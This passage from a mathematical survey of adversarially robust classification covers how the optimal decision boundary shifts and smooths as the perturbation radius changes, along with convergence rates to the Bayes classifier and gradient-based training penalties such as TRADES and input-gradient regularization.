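g + ε(∂_νρ + ρH) = 0.

This is the adversarial condition without its higher-order terms, so both problems have the same starting velocity. García Trillos and Murray conclude that, at first, the adversary changes the Bayes classifier in the same way that an explicit penalty on its boundary would.

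The two solutions separate as ε grows. In the disc example, the best radius is [1 + √(1 − 8ε)]/4 with the penalty and [1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)]/4 with the adversary. At ε = 0.05, the two radii are 0.444 and 0.437.

### Which ripples disappear

The penalised condition also tells us how much fine detail of the Bayes boundary survives. Let ρ be constant and let the Bayes boundary be a slight ripple

y = h(x) = a cos(2πx/ℓ),

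with label 1 below it and a much smaller than ℓ. Suppose g rises with height at a constant rate |∇g|, and let y = u(x) be the best boundary. On that boundary g = |∇g|(u − h). For a nearly flat curve, H is about −u″, which is positive at the crests. The condition becomes

|∇g|(u − h) = ερu″,

and its solution is the same ripple with a smaller amplitude:

u = h / (1 + (2πL/ℓ)²), where L = √(ερ/|∇g|).

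The length L sets the scale of the smoothing. A ripple of wavelength L keeps about 2.5 per cent of its amplitude, one of wavelength 2πL keeps 50 per cent, and one of wavelength 20L keeps about 91 per cent. The exact adversarial condition gives the same formula with L² replaced by L² + ε², a small correction when ε is small.

Since |∇g| = 2ρ|∇η| on the Bayes boundary, where η is the probability of label 1, the data density cancels and L = √(ε/(2|∇η|)). If the label probability goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and ε = 0.01, then L is 0.07, and every ripple with a wavelength below 0.44, or 44 times the perturbation radius, loses more than half its amplitude. If the labels change over a distance of only 0.01, L falls to 0.007, because straightening the boundary would then increase standard risk more.

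Corners become rounded on a similar scale. Morris and colleagues estimate that cutting back a right-angled corner by a distance r removes risk of order εr and adds risk of order r³. The two balance when r is of order √ε.

The ripple also shows that the velocity formula is accurate only for details much larger than L. Moving each point of the Bayes boundary by εv would give u = h(1 − (2πL/ℓ)²). For wavelengths ℓ below 2πL, u has the opposite sign to h, so crests would become troughs. The starting velocity therefore describes the best boundary's motion over a much shorter range of ε when the Bayes boundary has fine structure than when it is smooth.

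The best boundary also does not follow a mean curvature flow for long. If the velocity formula acted continuously, with ε as the time, the ripple's amplitude would be multiplied by exp(−(2πL/ℓ)²). At a wavelength of L, that would erase the ripple almost completely, whereas the best boundary retains a fortieth of it. In a flow, each curve evolves from the previous one, so the original gradually loses its influence. The Bayes boundary continues to influence the best boundary at every ε, because moving away from it increases standard risk.

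García Trillos and Murray ran the velocity formula as a flow in a two-dimensional example where each class consists of two Gaussian clusters and the Bayes boundary is S-shaped. The resulting curves were close to those from ordinary mean curvature flow. They attributed this to the small slope of the data density along the boundary. They intended the calculation as an illustration and did not compare the curves with the best boundaries at each ε.

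### The lowest achievable risk

The velocity also determines, up to second order, how the lowest achievable risk grows. Move the Bayes boundary outwards by εv, for any choice of v. Three terms matter:

- The standard risk rises by (ε²/2)∫|∇g|v² dS, because g grows from 0 to εv|∇g| over the strip that the boundary crosses.
- The first-order term changes by ε²∫v(∂_νρ + ρH) dS.
- The second-order term of the Bayes classifier, (ε²/2)∫|∇g| dS, changes only by an amount of order ε³.

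At each boundary point, the choice of v that minimises the sum is the velocity already found. Substituting it gives

lowest risk = R(Bayes) + ε∫ρ dS + (ε²/2)[∫|∇g| dS − ∫(∂_νρ + ρH)²/|∇g| dS] + higher terms,

with all integrals over the Bayes boundary. This assumes that the Bayes boundary is smooth and that |∇g| stays away from zero on it.

The slope is the weighted boundary measure of the Bayes classifier, even though the Bayes classifier is usually no longer the best once ε is positive, because moving the boundary reduces the adversarial risk only by an amount of order ε². In the example with two Gaussians of different widths, the last integral gives a predicted reduction of 0.071ε², which is 0.018 at ε = 0.5, compared with an actual reduction of 0.019.

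The Bayes classifiers for the interval and the disc have the same adversarial risk, 1/4 + ε + ε². The lowest achievable risks differ because the disc's boundary is curved and the best disc can shrink. On the interval, the best threshold doesn't move, so the coefficient of ε² stays at 1. For the disc, moving the boundary lowers this coefficient to 0. For the three-dimensional ball, it lowers the coefficient from 3/4 to −9/4, so the lowest risk rises at a decreasing rate as ε grows, even though the Bayes classifier's risk rises at an increasing rate.

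### A disc that shrinks and then vanishes

The disc is simple enough to follow to the end. Setting the derivative of its adversarial risk with respect to r to zero gives 4r² − 2r + 2ε + 4ε² = 0. The larger solution is the best radius:

r(ε) = [1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)]/4.

The smaller solution is a local maximum of the risk.

| ε | Best radius | Radius predicted by the starting velocity | Risk at the best radius | Risk of the unmoved disc |
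|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.2700 | 0.2704 |
| 0.05 | 0.437 | 0.450 | 0.2992 | 0.3025 |
| 0.08 | 0.377 | 0.420 | 0.3262 | 0.3364 |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.3413 | 0.3600 |

The disc shrinks faster as ε grows, because smaller circles have higher curvature. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.08, the length of its boundary falls from 3.14 to 2.37, while the curvature rises from 2 to 2.65. The equation of García Trillos and Murray therefore does not always reduce curvature, although they expected it to.

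A classifier that always predicts 0 misclassifies only the label-1 inputs, which make up a third of the data. The adversary cannot add to its errors, so its risk is 1/3 at every ε. The best disc reaches this risk at about ε = 0.089, when its radius is still 0.35. At larger ε, the constant classifier has lower risk, so the best boundary disappears abruptly.

Up to the jump, pairing inputs along rays from the centre proves that the disc is the best of all classifiers. At the jump, the pairing region reaches the centre of the disc, as it reached the ends of the interval in the one-dimensional example. From the jump onward, the lowest achievable risk stays at 1/3, because a stronger adversary cannot lower it.

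An expansion around ε = 0 does not reveal this jump, because it describes only regions close to the Bayes region, and the empty region is not one of them. After the jump, the formula for r(ε) still gives a disc, with a risk of 0.3413 at ε = 0.1, because small changes to the disc's radius cannot improve it. This local optimum disappears only near ε = 0.104, where the two solutions of the quadratic meet at r = 1/4. A method that follows the boundary in small steps would therefore keep a suboptimal disc from ε = 0.089 to 0.104. Detecting the jump requires comparing the disc's risk with that of the constant classifier, or checking whether the pairing still works.

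García Trillos and Murray expect such changes in the number or arrangement of regions to occur at isolated values of ε, where two different classifiers can be equally good. Between those values, if the best classifier is unique, they expect the equation of motion to apply again from the new starting point.

### How smooth the best boundaries are

The exact condition and the velocity formula assume a smooth boundary. Whether optimal boundaries are smooth depends partly on which optimal classifier one chooses.

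Bungert and colleagues showed that a single problem can have many optimal regions. The opening of a region A is the union of all balls of radius ε that fit inside A, so it leaves out the parts of A that are too narrow for such a ball. The closing is what remains of the whole space after removing all balls of radius ε that fit outside A, so it fills gaps that are too narrow. Neither operation raises the adversarial risk. If A is optimal, then so are its opening, its closing and every region in between.

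For example, the opening might consist of two touching discs of radius ε, and the closing might also include the two pointed gaps beside the point of contact. Points in the gaps can have either label without affecting the adversarial risk, so an optimal region can have an arbitrarily ragged edge there. Their paper also has an example with isolated data points where the boundaries of both the largest and smallest optimal regions are not the graph of any function at some points.

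Without restrictions on the data, a theorem can therefore guarantee smoothness only for at least one optimal region. To construct the differentiable boundary mentioned earlier, Bungert and colleagues take smoothed versions of the distance to the opening and the distance to the complement of the closing, and draw the new boundary where their ratio equals a suitable constant. The slope at two points on this boundary differs by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance between them. This rules out corners but still allows infinite curvature. They left open whether an optimal region with bounded curvature always exists. In one of their examples, no optimal region has a boundary that balls of radius greater than 0.41ε can touch from both sides at every point.

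The boundary may be smoother when the data have a density. In the abstract of the talk *Regularity guarantees for adversarially robust learning*, Morris announces that the boundary is twice continuously differentiable if the density is continuous and bounded. Morris first rules out corners and cusps by showing that explicit changes to the region near them would lower the risk, then uses the optimality condition to raise the smoothness elsewhere from one continuous derivative to two.

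In the plane it is easy to see why the second stage could work. Solving the exact condition for the curvature gives

κ = (1/ε) · [w₁ρ₁(x − εν) − w₀ρ₀(x + εν)] / [w₁ρ₁(x − εν) + w₀ρ₀(x + εν)].

If the boundary has one continuous derivative, its normal ν varies continuously. If the class densities are also continuous and positive, the right-hand side is continuous, and so is the curvature. In higher dimensions the condition fixes only a combination of the principal curvatures, so this step needs further argument.

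In the abstract of the September 2026 talk *Adversarial training*, Murray (2026) also mentions recent work that establishes smooth boundaries "under mild assumptions". Neither abstract contains a proof. A month later, both speakers and Stinson wrote in a joint paper that the regularity of optimal regions is "not well-understood in general". Morris and colleagues use the smooth case only to explain their idea, and their full proof does not assume that the best boundary is smooth.

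## Which classifier remains as the radius shrinks to zero, and how fast

The expansion describes one fixed classifier as ε shrinks. But the best classifier changes with ε, and its boundary may have details about as small as ε, for which the first-order term is never accurate. The limit for every fixed classifier is therefore not enough to determine how the best classifiers behave as ε shrinks. The velocity formula determines this, but only near a smooth Bayes boundary where the gradient of g is not zero.

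A function of one variable shows the difficulty. For each ε > 0, let f_ε equal 0 at x = ε and 1 everywhere else. At any fixed x, f_ε(x) is 1 once ε is small enough, so the pointwise limit is 1 everywhere. But the minimum of f_ε is 0 for every ε, and its minimizer, x = ε, approaches 0.

### Gamma-convergence

Gamma-convergence is a kind of limit that takes such moving points into account. Say that regions A_ε approach a region A if the volume on which they differ from A tends to zero. The nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to a functional P if two things hold for every A:

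- whenever regions A_ε approach A, their perimeters Per(A_ε, ε) are in the limit at least P(A);
- some regions A_ε approach A with perimeters that tend to P(A). These regions form a recovery sequence.

P(A) is thus the lowest limiting perimeter among sequences of regions that approach A. In the example with f, the Gamma-limit is 0 at x = 0 and 1 elsewhere, so its minimum is correctly at x = 0.

This works in general. Suppose that regions A_ε minimise some functional at each ε and approach A. Any competitor B has a recovery sequence B_ε, and the functional at each ε is no larger on A_ε than on B_ε. In the limit, P(A) is at most P(B), so A minimises the limit functional P. The argument assumes that the minimisers approach a limit, which requires a separate proof.

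Bungert and Stinson proved both parts for the nonlocal perimeter under these assumptions:

- the data lie in a bounded domain whose edge may have corners but no cusps;
- both class densities are bounded and have bounded variation, so they may jump, but only across surfaces of finite area;
- the data density stays above some positive constant throughout the domain.

If every part of the domain contains at least one of the two classes, though not necessarily both, then any sequence of regions whose nonlocal perimeters stay bounded as ε shrinks to zero has a subsequence that converges to a region with finite boundary measure.

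This can fail without bounded variation. Suppose label-0 inputs fill a Koch snowflake, label-1 inputs fill its surroundings, and the classifier gets every input wrong. The adversary cannot add any errors, so the nonlocal perimeter is zero at every ε, even though the boundary is infinitely long.

### The weight where densities jump

For continuous densities, P is the weighted boundary measure. No sequence of small shifts or ripples can do better than that in the limit.

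Where the class densities jump, P has a different weight. At a boundary point, write p₀(in) and p₀(out) for the values that the class-0 density approaches from inside and outside A, and define p₁(in) and p₁(out) in the same way. The weight is the smallest of three sums:

- p₀(out) + p₁(in), from leaving the boundary where it is;
- p₀(out) + p₁(out), from moving it outwards by ε;
- p₀(in) + p₁(in), from moving it inwards by ε.

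The remaining combination, p₀(in) + p₁(out), would require swapping the classifier's two labels, which is impossible for regions that approach A. If at least one class density is continuous at the point, the weight is the smaller of the data densities on the two sides.

Bungert and Stinson illustrate the weight with label-1 inputs of density 1 between −1 and 0 and label-0 inputs of density 1 between 0 and 1. The total mass is 2, so halving the risks below gives probabilities. The classifier assigns label 1 below 0 and makes no standard errors. The outer shell of its label-1 region contains only label-0 inputs and the inner shell only label-1 inputs, so the region's nonlocal perimeter is 2 at every small ε. Moving the boundary right by ε leaves no label-1 inputs in the inner shell, which reduces the perimeter to 1. The shifted regions approach the original one as ε shrinks, so the original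 region's limit value is 1.

| Shift to the right | Standard risk | Nonlocal perimeter | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2ε |
| ε/2 | ε/2 | 1.5 | 2ε |
| ε | ε | 1 | 2ε |
| 2ε | 2ε | 1 | 3ε |

The paper describes the shift as a "preemptive stabilizing perturbation" that reduces the adversarial risk. The shift does reduce the perimeter, but the increase in standard risk exactly cancels the benefit. No classifier can have an adversarial risk below 2ε here, because the adversary can pair each label-1 input between −2ε and 0 with a label-0 input almost 2ε to its right. The lowest adversarial risk therefore grows at rate 2, although the limit perimeter of the Bayes classifier is 1. Gamma-convergence of the perimeter alone does not determine how the adversarial problem behaves, because that problem also includes the standard risk.

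### Choosing among several Bayes classifiers

If both labels are equally likely throughout a region, any way of dividing it gives a Bayes classifier, and the velocity formula would divide by zero there. A weak adversary would probably break the tie in favour of the classifier with the smallest boundary.

To test this, subtract the Bayes risk from the adversarial risk and divide by ε:

[R(A) − R(Bayes)]/ε + Per(A, ε).

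This functional has the same minimisers as the adversarial risk at each ε. If the decision regions approach anything other than a Bayes classifier as ε shrinks to zero, the first term grows without limit. If they approach a Bayes classifier, differences in perimeter can determine which one remains, provided that the first term vanishes along a suitable recovery sequence.

Bungert and Stinson's selection theorem assumes this proviso, which they call a source condition after a similar requirement in the theory of inverse problems. The condition is that some Bayes classifier with the least limit perimeter has a recovery sequence that differs from it by a volume much smaller than ε. Any sequence of best adversarial classifiers then has a subsequence that approaches a Bayes classifier with the least limit perimeter. The condition holds if the densities are continuous and some Bayes classifier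 with the least limit perimeter has a smooth enough boundary, because that classifier can then serve as its own recovery sequence.

For instance, let the labels be equally likely between −1 and 1, where the data density is c(1 + x²), with label 0 more likely to the left and label 1 to the right. Every threshold b in the zone has the same standard risk. The adversary adds

cε(1 + b² + ε²/3),

as long as both shells stay inside the zone. The best threshold is b = 0, where the data are sparsest.

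With jumps the outcome can be different. In another example from the same paper, the class densities, in sixteenths, are as follows.

| Interval | Class-0 density | Class-1 density |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5 |

A classifier that assigns label 1 above a threshold α is a Bayes classifier for every α from −1 to 1, with standard risk 4/16. Its limit perimeter is 4/16 for every α above −1. At α = −1 the three sums are 5/16, 3/16 and 4/16, so the limit perimeter is 3/16. Setting α = −1 therefore minimizes the limit perimeter, and it gives label 1 to the whole zone. The limit perimeters differ because the class densities are unequal. If each class had density 4/16 where it occurs alone, every threshold would have a limit perimeter of 4/16.

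Bungert and Stinson offer this example as an illustration of the selection theorem, but it fails the source condition. To get a perimeter of 3/16, the boundary has to move ε to the left of −1, which adds 3ε/16 to the standard risk. Leaving the boundary at −1 gives an adversarial risk of 4/16 + 5ε/16, whereas a threshold at 0 gives only 4/16 + 4ε/16. No classifier does better than the threshold at 0, because the adversary can match label-0 inputs between −1 − 2ε and 1 with label-1 inputs just under 2ε to their right. The threshold at 0 is therefore a best classifier at every small ε, so without the source condition, the limit need not have the least perimeter when both densities jump at the same place.

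*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar selection result for two-layer networks. As the radius shrinks to zero, the limiting network minimises the boundary term plus a penalty on its weights.

### From volume to distance

Convergence in volume is weak because it lets a classifier keep a thin spike that reaches far from the Bayes boundary, or a tiny island of the wrong label, as long as its volume shrinks to zero. Morris and Murray (2025), in *Uniform convergence of adversarially robust classifiers*, ruled this out for continuous, bounded densities and a unique Bayes classifier. They showed that the Hausdorff distance between the classifier's region and the Bayes region tends to zero in every bounded part of the space. This distance is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the nearest point of the other.

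Even if the Bayes classifier is not unique, the best regions stay within any chosen distance of the set where label 1 is at least as likely as label 0, once ε is small enough. They also contain all the points where label 1 is strictly more likely, except those near the edge of the set formed by these points. In the example with density c(1 + x²), the threshold must therefore lie in or near the interval from −1 to 1, and the selection theorem then places it at 0.

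Morris and Murray also gave a rate. If the gradient of g is nonzero along the Bayes boundary, the distance is at most of order

ε^(1/(d+2)).

The exponent comes from the method of proof. In a ball of radius R where g exceeds δ, label 0 is clearly the better answer. If the best region A had a point near the centre of this ball, the points within ε of A would fill a volume of at least order ε^d there. Because A is optimal, that volume also has an upper bound. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller balls, d times in all, lowers the upper bound to order ε^(d+1)/(Rδ^(d+1)), which contradicts the lower bound once ε is below order Rδ^(d+1). At a distance D from the Bayes boundary, R and δ are both of order D, so A cannot extend that far once ε is below order D^(d+2).

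In high dimensions this rate is almost uninformative. With d = 3,072, halving the bound would require dividing ε by about 10⁹²⁵. Morris and Murray attributed the slow rate to the crude volume estimates in their proof and expected the true rate to be of order ε.

The same bound holds for a weaker adversary, whose attack counts only if a random move of length at most ε would change the label with probability above a fixed p. The result for that adversary holds up to sets of zero volume, assuming a best classifier exists.

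### Rates without the dimension in the exponent

In October 2026, Morris and colleagues removed the dimension from the exponent. They assume that, near the Bayes boundary, the class densities change at a bounded rate and the size of g grows at least in proportion to distance. Every best adversarial classifier then lies within a distance of the Bayes classifier that is at most

- of order √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, meaning that it is locally the graph of a function with bounded slope, which allows corners;
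- of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough for its normal to turn at a bounded rate.

Even when the Bayes boundary is arbitrarily irregular, the best region stays within order √ε of the Bayes region and contains every point that lies deeper than order √ε inside it. But if the Bayes region has a long, thin spike, the best classifier may drop the whole spike, and the tip is then far from the region that remains. A Lipschitz boundary has no such spikes, because a short move from any point near it leads well into the interior.

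The proof supposes that a best region A reaches a distance D outside the Bayes region and tries to improve it by removing a ball:

1. Choose a ball B of radius r near the farthest point of A, on the side where label 0 is more likely. Remove from A every point within ε of B.
2. The adversary can no longer cause errors on label-0 inputs in B. The risk falls by the class-0 mass of the part of B that lay within ε of A.
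3. Some label-1 inputs become errors in exchange, all of them within 2ε of B. Shrinking the ball of radius r + 2ε onto B moves each of these inputs by less than 2ε and places them all in the part of B described in step 2.
4. The shrinking changes volumes by a factor of (1 + 2ε/r)^d, which is about 1 + 2dε/r. The removal therefore lowers the risk if g exceeds an amount of order ε + dε/r throughout that part of B.

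A is already optimal, so the removal cannot lower its risk, and this limits D. The gap at distance D is at least of order D. If the boundary is irregular, the largest ball sure to stay on the correct side has a radius of order D, so the gap is also at most of order dε/D. Together, these two bounds make D at most of order √(dε). If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits beside it and barely touches the farthest part of A, so D is at most of order dε.

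These constants depend on the dimension d, and the earlier ball example shows that they must. In that example, the best ball starts to shrink at speed d − 1, so no bound of order ε can hold with a constant independent of d. The theorem covers every ε up to 1, but the proof gives useful information only for ε below order 1/d. For larger ε, the proof uses a constant so large that the bound exceeds the size of the region under consideration.

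### Why a corner moves by √ε

The square root comes from the balance already described for a right-angled corner in the plane, where rounding at scale h removes risk of order εh and adds risk of order h³. To find the constants, let the data density near the corner be 1, and let g change at unit rate with distance from the boundary. Replacing the tip with a quarter-circle of radius h that touches both sides swaps two straight pieces of length h for an arc of length πh/2, so the boundary becomes 0.43h shorter. To first order, this reduces adversarial risk by 0.43εh.

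The cost is cubic because the piece that changes label has an area of order h² and the gap on it is of order h. Integrating gives an added standard risk of 0.019h³. The total change,

−0.43εh + 0.019h³,

is lowest at h = 2.7√ε. The arc passes the old corner at a distance of 0.41h, or about 1.1√ε. At ε = 0.01 the boundary has retreated by 0.11, eleven times the perturbation radius.

The same balance holds for the tip of a cone in d dimensions. Cutting off the tip at scale h removes boundary of order h^(d−1), which lowers the first-order term by order εh^(d−1) and raises the standard risk by order h^(d+1). The two changes are equal when h² is of order ε, whatever the dimension. On a smooth curved boundary, moving a patch by h lowers the first-order term by order εh and raises the standard risk by order h², so h is of order ε.

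Morris and colleagues present the corner calculation as a heuristic because it compares only rounded corners and uses the first-order term in place of the exact risk. The evidence is firmer for smooth boundaries, where the pairing argument proved that the shrinking disc is the best of all classifiers. The disc's boundary moves by at least ε, so no general rate can be better than order ε.

### The same rates from a finite sample

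With a finite sample, the classifier assigns a label to each of n sampled points, and the adversary can move an input to any sampled point within ε. Suppose the sample can be turned into the true distribution without moving any mass farther than a distance of order s. For d above 2, s is (log n / n)^(1/d). Morris and colleagues proved that if s is small enough compared with ε, the two rates still hold with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

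| Bayes boundary | Distance to the best sample classifier | Condition on s | Sample size needed | Sample size for d = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | order √ε | below order ε^(3/2) | ε^(−3d/2) | 10¹⁵ |
| Smooth | order ε | below order ε^(2+κ), for any fixed κ > 0 | ε^(−2d) | 10²⁰ |

The sample sizes leave out constants, logarithms and κ. The conditions follow from the ball-removal proof. The sampling error in a set's mass can be roughly the mass within s of the set's edge, which for the sets in the proof is a fraction of order s/ε of the whole. The removal argument still works if this error is smaller than the gap g. The gap is of order √ε at distance √ε from the Bayes boundary, which requires s below ε^(3/2), and of order ε at distance ε, which requires s below ε².

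A badly chosen ball can cut off a thin sliver that is nearly all edge, which makes the error much larger than s/ε. The authors avoid such slivers by averaging over many radii and picking a good one. They also need a bound on the edge of a union of balls. ChatGPT supplied the first proof of that bound, which extended the theorem to norms such as ℓ∞.

Ideally, the sample would only need to resolve distances of order ε, which takes about ε^(−d) points, or 10¹⁰ in the same example. Bungert and Stinson come close to this by proving that their nonlocal perimeter on n random points Gamma-converges to the same limit P as long as ε shrinks more slowly than s. But the theorem gives no convergence rate and concerns the perimeter rather than the best classifier.

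Unlike the other results, the finite-sample rates also assume that both class densities stay above a positive constant throughout the domain. Every input must then have a real chance of carrying either label. In their 2024 paper, Bungert and Stinson had called this "an unreasonable constraint in the context of classification" because it requires the classes to be entirely mixed.

### Distance between boundaries and the conflict with robustness

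Morris and colleagues present their bounds as an answer to the claim that robustness reduces accuracy. Accuracy usually means low standard risk, but here it means a small Hausdorff distance to the Bayes classifier. A small distance implies a small loss in standard risk. For a smooth boundary, the loss is at most of order ε², as in the expansion of the lowest achievable risk. In the strip within order √ε of a Lipschitz boundary, the gap is of order √ε and so is the strip's volume, so the standard risk rises by at most order ε. The actual loss can be far smaller. In the corner example at ε = 0.01, the boundary moves by 0.11 while the standard risk rises by only 0.0004.

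The earlier claims of a conflict concern restricted classifiers. As Morris and colleagues recount, Tsipras and colleagues built a problem in which no linear classifier has both low standard risk and low adversarial risk. Nakkiran showed for another problem that the adversarial risk of a linear classifier plus some positive power of its standard risk is at least 1. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy. The new bounds support this reading for small radii, since they apply to classifiers defined by any region.

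Even with flexible classifiers, the conflict can remain at larger radii. In the example of ten stripes with alternating labels, each 0.1 wide, the Bayes classifier is also the best adversarial classifier up to ε = 0.025, but at ε = 0.1 its adversarial risk is twice that of a constant classifier. The theorem does not cover this example because the class densities have jumps. Smoothing the jumps slightly would make the theorem apply, but would leave the conflict at ε = 0.1 almost unchanged. The theorem would guarantee only that the conflict fades at radii much smaller than the stripe width.

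The conflict can also return when a classifier is learned from data. Zhang and colleagues find that in nonparametric classification, no learned classifier attains the best worst-case rates for both standard and adversarial risk at a certain range of radii.

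## Using the first-order term as a training penalty

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes gradually with a network's weights. The number of training errors stays constant until an input crosses the decision boundary, and then it jumps. The number of training inputs in the shells around the boundary also changes only in jumps. A training penalty on the boundary therefore has to use the network's continuous score, before a threshold turns it into a label.

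### From regions to scores

Let u(x) be a score between 0 and 1. Each threshold t defines a region Aₜ, the inputs with u(x) ≥ t. The boundaries for t and t + dt lie dt/|∇u| apart, so a patch of area dS between them encloses a volume of dS dt/|∇u|. Multiplying by |∇u|ρ and adding up the patches gives the coarea formula:

∫ |∇u| ρ dx = ∫₀¹ (weighted boundary measure of Aₜ) dt.

The left side is the average length of the score's gradient over the data. We can estimate it by averaging |∇u| over the training inputs, without locating the boundary or knowing any labels.

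Bungert and colleagues use an analogue for positive radii. For a label-0 input they replace |∇u| with the largest rise in the score within reach, divided by ε, and for a label-1 input with the largest fall, divided by ε. The average over the data is a nonlocal total variation, TV(u, ε), and it equals the average of Per(Aₜ, ε) over all thresholds. Standard risk averages in the same way, because |u(x) − y| is the share of thresholds that give the wrong answer on an input x with label y. Therefore

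E|u(x) − y| + ε · TV(u, ε) = ∫₀¹ R(Aₜ, ε) dt.

An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so no score does better than the best region. If a score attains the minimum, almost every threshold gives an optimal region. The left side is convex in u, so minimising it is an exact convex relaxation of the search over regions.

Consider an example where inputs x lie between 0 and 1, the label probability at x is x, and ε = 0.1. The objective is the average adversarial risk over all thresholds. It is 0.433 for the score u(x) = x, which equals the label probability, and 0.36, the lowest achievable risk, for a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5.

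Adversarial training also minimises the left side if the loss is |u − y|. The problem is convex in the function u, but a network's score is not a linear function of its weights, so training can still stop at a poor local minimum. Zhang, Xing and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on their split of the error into natural and boundary error. It essentially replaces the factor ε in front of the perimeter with a weight the user can choose, as Bungert and colleagues note in their work on mean curvature flow.

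Averaging |∇u| takes little computation but is unreliable for steep scores. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0001, only about one of 10,000 uniformly distributed training inputs falls on the slope, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. The estimated penalty is then zero even though the boundary still exists. About 1,100 of the same inputs contribute to the nonlocal version at ε = 0.1, but it takes more computation because it requires a search for the highest or lowest score around every input.

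### Penalising the input gradient

Many training methods apply the same idea to the loss. If the loss ℓ(x) is differentiable, moving x by a small vector v changes the loss by about v·∇ℓ. The largest such change over moves of norm at most ε is ε‖∇ℓ‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. To first order, an adversary therefore raises the average loss by ε times the average of ‖∇ℓ‖\*.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, train with the squared gradient norm instead. They derive it by letting the adversary choose a perturbation v of any size, rather than within a fixed radius, and subtracting ‖v‖²/(2δ) from the resulting increase in loss. For a linear loss, the largest net gain is (δ/2)‖∇ℓ‖\*². If the second derivative of the loss is at most C in every direction and δC is below 1, the largest net gain is at most 1/(1 − δC) times that value.

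How closely a gradient penalty matches the boundary penalty depends on the loss. With the loss |u − y|, the gradient has length |∇u| for either label, so the coarea formula applies directly. As the score steepens, the boundaries for different thresholds move closer together and the penalty tends to the weighted boundary measure. It no longer does so if the gradient is squared or the loss is cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the score given to the true label). The table shows all three penalties for the one-dimensional example, with the logistic score u(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 0.5)/τ)), which rises more steeply as τ shrinks.

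| Width τ | Average of \|∇u\| | Average of \|∇u\|² | Average gradient norm of the cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 2.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 167 | 250 |

The decision boundary is at 0.5 in every row, and its weighted measure is 1. The squared penalty grows as τ shrinks because a slope of width τ has a gradient of order 1/τ, and the squared gradient integrates to order 1/τ over that width. A network can lower this penalty by making its score shallower, without moving the boundary.

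The cross-entropy penalty grows for a different reason. An input far on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss proportional to its distance from the boundary, with gradient 1/τ. The average is therefore close to the standard risk divided by τ, here 0.25/τ. If the class densities are continuous, correctly classified inputs close to the boundary add exactly as much to this average as misclassified inputs there subtract, so the limit contains no boundary term. The limit does contain a boundary term if the classifier makes no errors and the two classes meet at the boundary. The penalty then tends to ln 2, about 0.69, times the slope of the adversarial risk.

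A small gradient is not enough for robustness. Dividing a network's outputs by 100 shrinks the gradients and leaves every prediction unchanged. Finlay and Oberman make the missing conditions explicit with a margin loss: the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right one, which is negative on correctly classified inputs. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which this loss can exceed its linear approximation within radius ε. No attack of that size can succeed on x if

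−ℓ(x) ≥ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε).

The margin must be large relative to the gradient, and the loss must be nearly linear out to distance ε. For a real network, Finlay and Oberman can only estimate ω by sampling, so the bound is a guide and does not certify robustness.

The gradient penalty also has a practical difficulty: it is already a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman avoid differentiating twice by evaluating the loss at x and at a point a short distance h along the gradient, then dividing the difference by h. This let them train robust ImageNet classifiers in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50 per cent longer than ordinary training. They found the results competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and attacks that don't use gradients exposed no hidden weaknesses.

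*On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) derives first- and second-order penalties from an adversary who shifts the data distribution. The paper applies these penalties to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the layers are treated as steps in time and the weights as controls that steer all the inputs at once, training becomes an optimal control problem. Adding the penalties increases the number of state variables only by a factor that doesn't depend on the dimension. The paper uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, the classical optimality conditions for such problems, to motivate training algorithms.

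### Why ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparser

A saliency map displays the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel, to show which parts of an image influence the prediction most. Adversarially trained networks tend to have cleaner, sparser maps than ordinary ones. This may be because the penalty uses the dual of the adversary's norm. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which favours gradients concentrated in few coordinates.

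Lunk, Garreau and colleagues made this precise for two-layer networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their network f has m hidden neurons with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. They minimise the average loss on n training inputs, plus ε times the sample version of the nonlocal total variation, plus λ times a weight-decay penalty on the squared weights. The main theorem lets ε and λ shrink to zero while n and m grow, under these conditions:

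- the class densities are continuous and the data density is positive throughout the domain;
- λ/ε tends to a positive number α;
- (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) both tend to zero.

One choice that works is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). With probability 1, some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a function that minimises

∫ ‖∇f‖\* ρ dx + α · (weight norm of f)

among all functions of the limiting class with the lowest expected loss. For a linear classifier with weights w and an ℓ∞ adversary, the expression is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a penalty that statisticians use to obtain sparse weights.

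The dimension does not appear in any exponent here, whereas the finite-sample rates for arbitrary regions needed at least ε^(−3d/2) points. The difference comes from weight decay, which limits how steep the network can be and so keeps it from bending around individual inputs. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it covers only networks whose objective is at or very close to the minimum, which training may not find. Its objective matches that of standard adversarial training only for particular losses. For the cross-entropy loss it is a variant, which the experiments compare with the standard objective.

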